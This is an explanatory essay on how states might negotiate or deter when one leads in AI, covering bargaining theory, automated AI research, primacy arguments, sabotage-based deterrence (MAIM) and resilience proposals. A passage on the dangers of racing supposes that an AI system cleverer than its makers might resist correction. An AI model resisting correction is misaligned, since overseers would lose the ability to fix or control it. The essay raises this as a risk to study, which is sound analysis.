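# Negotiating a balance of power when one state leads in AI

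## What an AI head start is and why it makes agreements hard

When one state pulls ahead in artificial intelligence, its rivals have reason to worry about how it will use the advantage, and the leader has reason to worry that they will try to stop it. Policy researchers have proposed a range of arrangements, including promises about how the leader may use its systems, limits on development, joint ownership and new international bodies. The proposals draw on arms control and on a roughly thirty-year-old theory of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

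The states in question are currently the United States and China, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places at the forefront of AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits the United States with several advantages and sees some chance that it will build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive work significantly before anyone else does. The leading state is the one with the more capable AI, and the trailing state is the rival trying to offset that advantage. The theory is the same whichever country leads.

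Patell and Guest argue that a state can lead in AI even though private companies build the strongest models, because its government can buy what those companies make. The US government began to do this in 2025 with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also assume close ties between a government and its companies where few exist. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw a sign of American state power in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, a British-based laboratory owned by Google.

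### What a lead consists of

A lead in AI has several parts, and a rival can copy some of them far more easily than others.

A trained model is a large file of numbers, so anyone who steals the file has the model. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), cites work at the research organisation RAND that found the leading companies were years away from reliably defending against sophisticated state attackers. He concludes that other states will, by default, not be far behind the United States, and that their main limit will be a shortage of computing power.

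Computing power, or compute, means the chips and capacity that train and run AI. No one can steal it over a network. American firms such as Nvidia, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, make most of the advanced chips, though Brundage expects that China may come to produce a larger share.

Algorithms are the know-how, which includes better training methods, better artificial data, and ways of getting more out of the same chips. Deployment is the step from a capable system to economic or military strength. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same Perry World House volume, stresses that this step may be much slower than the others. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a state still needs factories and production processes, and its military then has to make thousands of decisions before it can use the swarm in combat. Early adopters do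 gain an advantage, and Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

A state can lead in some parts of AI and trail in others. It could have the best models but deploy them more slowly than its rival. A treaty based only on chip counts would not account for algorithms.

### How a lead could widen

In most technologies the follower has an easier time than the pioneer. AI may differ because it can do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this argument. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI systems that do research well effectively add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. Better software can be used in research almost at once, whereas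 new chips depend on factories that take years to build. By the paper's estimate, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

Part of this has already happened. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and by August it did 26%. By mid-August, software agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined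 tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much progress the agent-hours produce, and research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues use *r* for the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gains from better AI, and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, the gains more than offset the difficulty, and progress accelerates for as long as that holds. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress,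 the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Other factors may well slow or prevent the explosion. Experiments need compute, and the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce the explosion if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether they do is unsettled. Training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and real-world feedback is slow in fields such as biology. *Measuring AI R&D Automation (2026)* describes the loop as one potential mechanism and calls the empirical evidence limited. Chan and colleagues say that the gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

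The loop could turn a modest lead into a large one, even if the trailing state never slows down. Suppose the trailing state runs exactly the same process six months behind the leader. At today's pace, the gap between them is six months of progress. Once the leader has worked at ten times that pace for six months, the gap is five years of progress at today's pace, although the trailing state is still only six months behind in calendar time. The gap would shrink again if the leader ran into a bottleneck, and theft or imitation could shorten the delay itself. But the possibility of such a large gap is enough to make waiting look dangerous to a negotiator in the trailing state.

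### What the trailing state fears

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can impose its will on the other major states. Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, argues that the phrase meant more before 1945 than it does now. Back then, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's, which in turn depended on its population, economy and allies. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, a rich state that led in AI still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless AI could disarm the rival or shield the leading state almost perfectly from nuclear attack.

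A state whose lead overcame such obstacles would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI can provide this advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. But their argument depends on perception, because a government that merely believes its rival is about to gain such an advantage may fear for its country's survival and act on that fear.

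A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects a rival to be much stronger later. Writers on AI often call this preemptive war, which strictly means striking because whoever strikes first has the better chance. Brundage uses "preemptive" this way when he describes a state attacking to keep another from reaching an intolerable capability. He says the danger should be taken seriously because the Cold War reached its partial stability after years of diplomacy and strategic thought, while AI could change the strategic situation, or seem to, within weeks or months.

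Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such a war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both front-runners have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out to identify the variables that would make states more or less likely to attack. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that an attack is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one, which suggests that the leader may be more tempted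 to strike than its rival.

Even a low probability of war between nuclear powers deserves some attention, and the same pressures can lead to sabotage, cyberattacks or a crisis over Taiwan even without a war. An agreement would have to overcome the obstacles that sometimes prevent states from settling even when they have every reason to.

### Why rational states fail to settle

War is expensive, so both sides would normally prefer some division of the stakes to fighting over them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from this observation and asked what keeps states from agreeing on such a division beforehand. In his example, two players bargain over $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. The fight is worth $30 to each player (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split between $31–69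 and $69–31, a bargaining range that exists because fighting is costly.

Fearon's answer has two main parts. The first is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. If each player in the example is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Two rational players with the same information would not disagree this much, so at least one must know something the other does not. Talking doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a weak state benefits if its rival thinks it is strong, and a state that explains exactly how it would win may no longer be able to win that way.

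This problem is worse with AI than it was with missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Outsiders can reasonably estimate how much compute a country has, because large data centres require visible construction and a great deal of electricity. It is harder for them to see who controls the chips and what is running on them. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and adds that there is no obvious threshold for starting one. Proving a hidden algorithmic advance to an adversary is also risky, because the adversary may learn to copy it from the proof.

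Fearon's other cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even if the states know everything about each other and neither is especially greedy, because no authority can hold a state to its word after its position improves. A rising state would like to promise moderation to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but its rival knows that it can get more by bargaining again once it is strong.

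In Fearon's account, a declining state may therefore attack because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. His historical case is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. A stronger Russia would have pressed harder in the Balkans even if it never marched on Berlin or Vienna, and a promise not to would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon notes that the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive probably made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

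### A prize over four periods

A small example shows the commitment problem. A leading and a trailing state divide a prize worth 1 in each of four periods. Either can go to war at any time. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, once, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and every later one. In the first period, the trailing state would win a war with probability 0.5. From the second period on, the leader's AI reduces that probability to 0.1. Both states know all of this.

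War now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 to the trailing state.

A war in period two would bring the trailing state 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the leader makes the demands from then on, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, it will offer just enough to prevent that war, so the trailing state gets only 0.2 from those later periods. In period one, the most the leader can offer is the entire prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the trailing state, which is less than it expects from war in period one, so it attacks.

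Yet both states lose by fighting now. War now is worth 1.9 to the leader as well, so together they get 3.8 out of a possible 4. Both would do better under a binding split that gave the trailing state more than 0.475 but less than 0.525 of the prize in every period. Both know this, but they fail to reach such a deal because the leader would break it in period two.

In the example, the trailing state would still do better by fighting now even if it could bargain harder than Fearon's model allows. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) supplies a test that does not depend on who makes the offers, based on the most the rising state could credibly give away later. That amount is whatever remains after the rising state has received as much as it could get by fighting. Here the leader could get 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 of the remaining 3 by fighting in period two, so it can credibly promise at most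 0.4. Peace is then worth at most 1.4 to the trailing state, well short of the 1.9 it could get by fighting now.

Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down, even with complete information, when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. Both the size and the speed of the shift therefore matter. The table shows this by varying the example, while keeping Fearon's assumption that the leader makes the demands.

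| Trailing state's chance of winning, periods 1 to 4 | War now | Most it can get from peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | Peace |
| 0.5, 0.37, 0.23, 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Peace |

In the second row the leader gains less, and it can concede enough to the trailing state to keep the peace. In the last row the trailing state ends up exactly as weak as in the first, but it declines in even steps and keeps enough strength at each one to bargain for the next. Peace survives, but the leader has to make large concessions early, giving up 0.9 of the first period's prize. The two states can therefore negotiate a slow decline but not a sudden one of the same depth. This is why the feedback argument, which predicts a sudden decline, matters so much here.

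Whether war is rational also depends on how much it would destroy. In a version of Powell's model with no final period, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake. When the states care enough about the future, war follows if the trailing state's chance of winning drops by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, the threshold is at least 100 points, and no shift in power is large enough to exceed it. An all-out nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than half. Sabotage of a data centre or a limited cyberattack would destroy less, so in the model a trailing state has far more reason to consider those. The model assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker and that both agree on the odds, but a government unsure whether the leader's AI will work at all has an additional reason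 to wait.

Powell also argues that uncertainty alone doesn't explain some wars well. In the late 1930s, Britain was at first unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions. War came as Britain learned more about those aims and found that it was unwilling to satisfy them. Likewise, better information about a rival's AI would not necessarily reassure other states if it showed that the AI was about to become much more capable.

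### Four ways to change the calculation

Proposals for dealing with an AI lead would bind the leader, limit it, share what it has, or deter it. Each changes a different part of this calculation.

Binding the leader means letting it grow strong while making sure it keeps its promises. Patell and Guest study a version they call restraint, in which the leading state chooses not to threaten its rivals' survival even when it could. It can formalize this choice in a sovereignty guarantee, which assures other states of their security even if the balance of power shifts. There has to be a penalty for breaking the guarantee, and one possibility is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the leader loses if it breaks its commitment. In the example, the leader would collect 1.5 over the last three periods under an even split but could take 2.8 by reneging, so the assets in escrow must be worth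 more than 1.3. If the leader hands over the whole first prize in advance, it owes only 0.9 afterwards, and the amount needed in escrow falls to 0.7. Both amounts are large relative to a prize of 1, and losing them might not deter a leader that AI had made enormously rich.

Limiting the leader means preventing or slowing the shift in power. In the example, keeping the trailing state's chance of winning at one third or higher would be enough. A balance-of-power guarantee aims to do this by assuring every party that no party's AI development will put it far ahead of the others. Fearon notes that a rising state can have its own reason to accept such a limit, because doing so may avert an attack. Limits depend on verification, which shows whether a party is keeping a rule, and on enforcement, which stops or punishes a breach. An inspector who detects a violation, for example, may have no power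 to end it. A hardware-enabled guarantee, which is a mechanism built into AI chips, could do some of both by proving how the chips' owner is using them or by blocking forbidden uses.

Sharing changes the same probability by strengthening the trailing state. Fearon sees a precedent in the classical European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. The danger is that the trailing state may exploit the agreement, or the strength it gains while the agreement lasts, at the leader's expense. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon showed in later work, which Powell extends, that states can trade away strategic assets peacefully as long as each small transfer shifts the balance only a little, though a single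 large transfer can tip it. This condition is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows in advance whether access to a given model is a small transfer or a large one.

Deterrence doesn't require an agreement. The trailing state threatens harm that would outweigh what the leader gains from exploiting its lead, or from having the lead at all. In the example, the leader would have to concede 0.9 in the later periods to keep the peace, and it will prefer to fight unless war would do it at least 0.6 in damage instead of 0.1. Secure nuclear forces would do far more damage than that, which is the core of Fearon's argument that an AI lead would not overturn deterrence. A trailing state that doubts its forces will stay secure might instead threaten to attack the leader's AI projects before they mature. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that this threat gives the leader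 a motive to hurry, because a leader fast enough to reach superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it.

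## Doing without an agreement: holding the lead or deterring the leader

What a state will accept in a negotiation depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail. A leading state has little reason to give anything up if it expects to keep its lead and use it well, and a trailing state that expects to be able to stop the leader in time has little reason to settle for promises. Both expectations have serious defenders, and a state can act on either without the other side's agreement.

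### The case for holding the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for American primacy in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work) to bring a military advantage that perhaps only nuclear weapons have matched. An authoritarian government could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. He thinks China could catch up once its leaders take superintelligence seriously, especially while American laboratories remain easy to steal from. He wants an alliance of democracies to hold the advantage if anyone does.

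Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is harder to dismiss. He thinks the most dangerous period will be when AI is rapidly improving AI. Two rivals that enter it level will each drop their precautions for fear that the other will finish first, whereas a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" parts of that lead to stop and check its work. Washington could then use its lead to oversee the building of an international safety regime.

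Suppose the leader is six months ahead and progress is running at ten times today's pace. The leader can spend three of those months on safety and still be three months ahead, which is equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A leader only two weeks ahead has almost no time for safety. Even a long lead only makes caution possible, and the leader still has to choose it. Each month spent on safety also brings the rival a month closer, so Aschenbrenner wants to use the same months for both safety and military advantage.

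Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a diplomatic version of this position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep adversaries from getting the same hardware. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

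This is a kind of bargain, but the coalition sets the terms, and the trailing state receives them after it has lost the power to refuse. The offer is also weak in the way any rising state's promise is, because nothing would oblige the coalition to keep sharing once its rivals had stopped competing.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the core of this plan. He still thinks that nobody can stop AI development, and that democracies can use chip export controls to gain time to build more carefully. He now puts more emphasis on how democracies themselves might use AI. According to the news site The Decoder, his central demand is that they use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He worries about autonomous weapons and AI in strategic decisions because too few people might control them. Yet he still favours using AI to "disrupt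 and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official reading the essay would find limits that mainly protect the citizens of democracies, alongside an open intention to weaken governments like China's.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks Amodei's adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. He also objects to what he reads as a commitment to racing.

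### Export controls and current US policy

Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular countries. They target the part of an AI lead that is hardest for a rival to copy. By slowing the rival, they can also help the leader get ahead without speeding up its own work. Rushing would use up the safety margin it hoped to create.

Controls also make theft less useful. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney notes that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A state that stole a model but had a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, so its AI research workforce would be much smaller.

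The main weakness of the policy is that better methods can substitute for hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent considerably less on its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American companies spent on comparable systems, and senior US officials said they were surprised. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let states build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. Controls can therefore delay the trailing state, but nobody knows for how long. They may also convince that state that the leader means to keep it behind for good, which would make negotiation harder. However, the leader could later offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections or limits.

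American policy follows only part of the primacy argument. The Trump administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and has promised to remove regulations that stand in the way. In 2024, Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. But the administration has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. They also see little concern in the administration about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. If they are right, the United States is pursuing primacy without fully adopting the restrictions or the caution that Amodei considers essential to it.

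### The dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could go wrong for the United States in three ways: a rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI.

At most one state can win the race, and it might not be the one that is ahead now. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. If Washington acts on that claim, it could cause China to start racing.

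The danger of war comes partly from the motive to attack before a rival grows stronger and partly from haste. A state that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines so that its deterrent would survive a surprise attack. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Several nations have given assurances that people will stay in charge of such decisions, but Rendall and colleagues are not confident that every nuclear power would keep to them. An automated system might also miss something in a crisis that a person would grasp intuitively.

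They consider loss of control the worst danger. Nobody can yet be sure that an AI system will have the goals its makers intend, and a system cleverer than its makers might resist correction. Ignoring this problem is quicker and easier than solving it, so whoever ignores it has an advantage in a race. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the front-runners to do safety research together. If several states are close to superintelligence, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

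They also challenge Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. The United States must then either frighten China into accepting its safety regime or disarm China and overthrow its government without intolerable harm. The plan also requires an American government with that much power to want a safety regime. The monopoly is meant to prevent a foreign dictatorship, but it could also make a dictatorship possible in the United States.

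Aschenbrenner agrees that a tight race is dangerous, so the disagreement is about whether the United States can hold a comfortable lead without provoking such a race. If China is not racing, the leader loses little by slowing down, and the argument for haste is weak. If China is racing and refuses all limits, slowing down may put the less careful state in front. Rendall and colleagues' best answer to the second case is to do safety research and share the results, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would reduce the danger of an accident, but it would do little for a state that feared domination by a rival whose AI worked as intended.

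### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A trailing state that distrusts the leader's offers can try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

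The argument for deterrence starts from the trailing state's position. A leader that builds superintelligence can use it to dominate every other state, or can lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the trailing state's survival, so that state will try to disable the leader's project before it matures. A leader that expects this will also expect a bid for dominance to fail, and will not make one.

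The argument depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that they are in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that the most advanced systems need data centres that are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind.

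MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM deters by threatening to interrupt a project before it succeeds, rather than by threatening revenge as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticisms based on how well a state could retaliate or identify its attacker. The risk of sabotage makes a project a poor investment even if the saboteur is never identified.

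Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default condition between great powers. They want to make the standoff less likely to go wrong, and they do not advocate attacks. States would discuss in advance which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would start with mild measures to give a rival a chance to back down. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to superintelligence. Inspectors, eventually with help from AI, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. The strategy also includes continued competition in AI and restrictions on the spread of advanced chips, which advocates of primacy also support.

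They expect deterrence to lead to agreements because it would make secrecy risky. A leader whose rival might attack a harmless project by mistake has a reason to show that the project is harmless. The trailing state can back a demand for inspections with a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary states are unlikely to accept a halt to development unless they can detect and stop violations. They intend the standoff to last for some years, until states can replace it with a system of deterrence that relies more on verification and less on spying.

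Delaney estimates how likely all this is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the trailing state. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one person's judgements, but they show that a sequence of events can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not. Still, the leader would have to be very confident to ignore a one-in-four chance.

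### Seeing a bid in time

A state can only disrupt a project it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres, which foreign intelligence can track, are unreliable signs of progress. His example is DeepSeek's R1, whose developers attributed its low cost partly to better algorithms. A rival state might see a stockpile of chips and attack what was really a national cloud-computing programme, or learn of a new model design too late. Development is also spread over many laboratories and sites, which makes it harder to monitor. Closer spying creates a further problem, because an agent who can find out how far a laboratory has got may also be able to steal its methods.

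In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis finds that the plan is circular. The trailing state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening disruption. But the threat works only if that state can already tell when the leader has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself. Intelligence agencies will watch foreign laboratories and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone calls it deterrence, and a state that sees little may attack early out of fear. The steps Hendrycks and Khoja propose at least give that state a way to learn more. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the race would be calm without MAIM, but it does not break Abecassis's circle. The trailing state could begin with spying and mild pressure and ask for inspections as the pressure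 grew, but it would be applying that pressure when it knew least about its target.

### Drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to draw a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. But companies approach this point gradually. No single day in the recent rise of automated research at Anthropic, for example, marks the start of a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), contrast this with a nuclear launch, which everyone recognises. A leader could advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

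Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. Once AI systems capable of autonomous research are running, the trailing state has little time before they might produce something decisive. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would give more warning but would delay many useful applications of AI.

On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. The estimates in Chan and colleagues' paper are compatible with this. Hendrycks and Khoja add that inspections could support an earlier line if the time proved too short.

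They also argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold is. But everyone knows that bringing down a power grid is a hostile act, so a state can stay well away from that line. AI training is different because companies routinely train better models, and a vague threat leaves the leader guessing which of this work would cross the line.

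### Delay, denial and punishment

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone even if the trailing state could carry it out. A state that gives up its AI programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it has little to lose by continuing. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

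Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it, because developers can recover lost work and an attacker is unlikely to reach all of their hardware. He has watched tabletop exercises in which people play the two governments in an AI race. The players often sabotage each other, and both programmes continue more slowly.

The four-period example from the previous section gives an idea of how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose the two states share each prize evenly, and the trailing state would answer a bid for dominance with sabotage but not war. A successful bid would bring the leader 2.8 over the last three periods instead of 1.5, a gain of 1.3. If the attempt lowers the leader's payoff by 0.2, it is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 0.2/1.3, or about 15%. Sabotage must therefore work about 85% of the time to deter the attempt.

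Suppose that sabotage always works but only delays the bid by one period. The leader still gains 0.9 over the last two periods, well above the cost, so the trailing state would have to keep attacking. Sabotage could be less reliable if the trailing state also threatened punishment. If a foiled bid also brought damage worth 0.5 to other things the leader valued, sabotage that permanently ended the bid would have to work only about 61% of the time. Abecassis similarly concludes, without using numbers, that the threat would probably have to extend beyond AI projects to be strong enough, and he considers such threats less stable.

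Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat could steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and protecting its projects would divert resources from research. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, others would learn what it intended. They also doubt that any state would press on at all costs against such a response. These are reasons to expect a slower race with clearer signals, but they do not establish the original promise that no state would make a bid.

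### Escalation

An attack on a nuclear-armed state's AI industry could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such American warnings to show that vague threats can deter, but the warnings deter an attack similar to the one on which MAIM relies. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of disruption in practice, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, involved a target without nuclear weapons.

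The RAND commentary warned that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". It also described the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that a state that threatens to disrupt such a project is defending itself and the balance of power. They expect opinion to shift towards their view as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that, without cooperation, rational states will escalate anyway. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best systems.

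Whether they are right depends largely on how fast the lead would grow. If it would grow suddenly, the trailing state already has a strong motive to attack, and agreed steps and warnings could make its behaviour less erratic. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state gains an absolute advantage. In that case the trailing state has little motive to attack, and teaching both governments to think in terms of sabotage could create the risk of attack that it was meant to manage.

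### Exposed or protected

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is close to the opposite of MAIM. The two states would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would improve its intelligence on the other, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. Each would also prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could get away with a first strike, and that MAIM would make first strikes the basis of the system.

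Two of the three people who wrote the RAND commentary have thus gone on to recommend resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is the other version of this recommendation. It argues that the United States should be able to survive the arrival of human-level AI whoever gets there first, without trying to win the race or slow it. Another RAND paper from 2026 argues that a state that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it manages the risks better. A government that believes this has less reason to panic about coming second. The argument offers little reassurance, however, if the winner can use its first months of superiority to prevent any later competition.

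A leader could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of protecting AI projects, concealing their progress, and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than deterrence without agreed lines, and it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They also say that by accepting MAIM, the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. The measures that serve deterrence are often the opposite of those that serve primacy, as this comparison drawn from Delaney's review and the earlier article shows.

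| Choice | To make deterrence by sabotage work | To keep the leader free to race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Build them in remote places and leave them vulnerable | Harden them and spread training over several sites |
| Security | Stop short of the highest level, so that rivals can see in | Hide the state of development from rivals |
| Response to an attack | Negotiate a slowdown that binds both sides | Commit in advance to severe retaliation |
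| Message to the trailing state | A race to superintelligence endangers you | We do not plan to crush you with our lead |

A leader that combines elements of the two columns may get the benefits of neither. Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as confirming hostile intent, while Mazarr recommends protection as a way to calm both sides. The trailing state sees the same reinforced building in either case and has to guess why the leader built it.

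### What the states expect when they sit down to talk

Beliefs about sabotage affect both the terms of a deal and whether one is possible. The earlier bid costs 0.2, and successful sabotage would end it for good. If both states think the bid has about a 15% chance of success, the leader expects no more from trying than from an even split. If both put the chance at 50%, the leader expects 2.45 and the trailing state 1.35. Together these make 3.8 of the available 4, so both states can still gain by agreeing, but the leader will insist on well over half.

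Talks can fail when the two states disagree about the chance of success, even if each would keep any promise it made. Suppose the leader puts the chance at 75% and the trailing state puts it at 25%. The leader then expects almost 2.8 and the trailing state almost 1.7, and no division of 4 can give both states that much.

Both states could easily be this confident, because each has private information about its own strength and good reason to hide it. For example, a trailing state that demonstrated how it would disable a data centre would also show the leader which weakness to repair.

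## Letting the leader keep its lead but binding how it is used

A leading state that fears an attack can become less threatening without giving up its lead. It can keep developing AI while showing its rivals that it will not use AI to destroy them as independent states. Patell and Guest work out this strategy of restraint for the United States. They want policymakers to weigh it against the alternatives, but do not claim that it is the best option.

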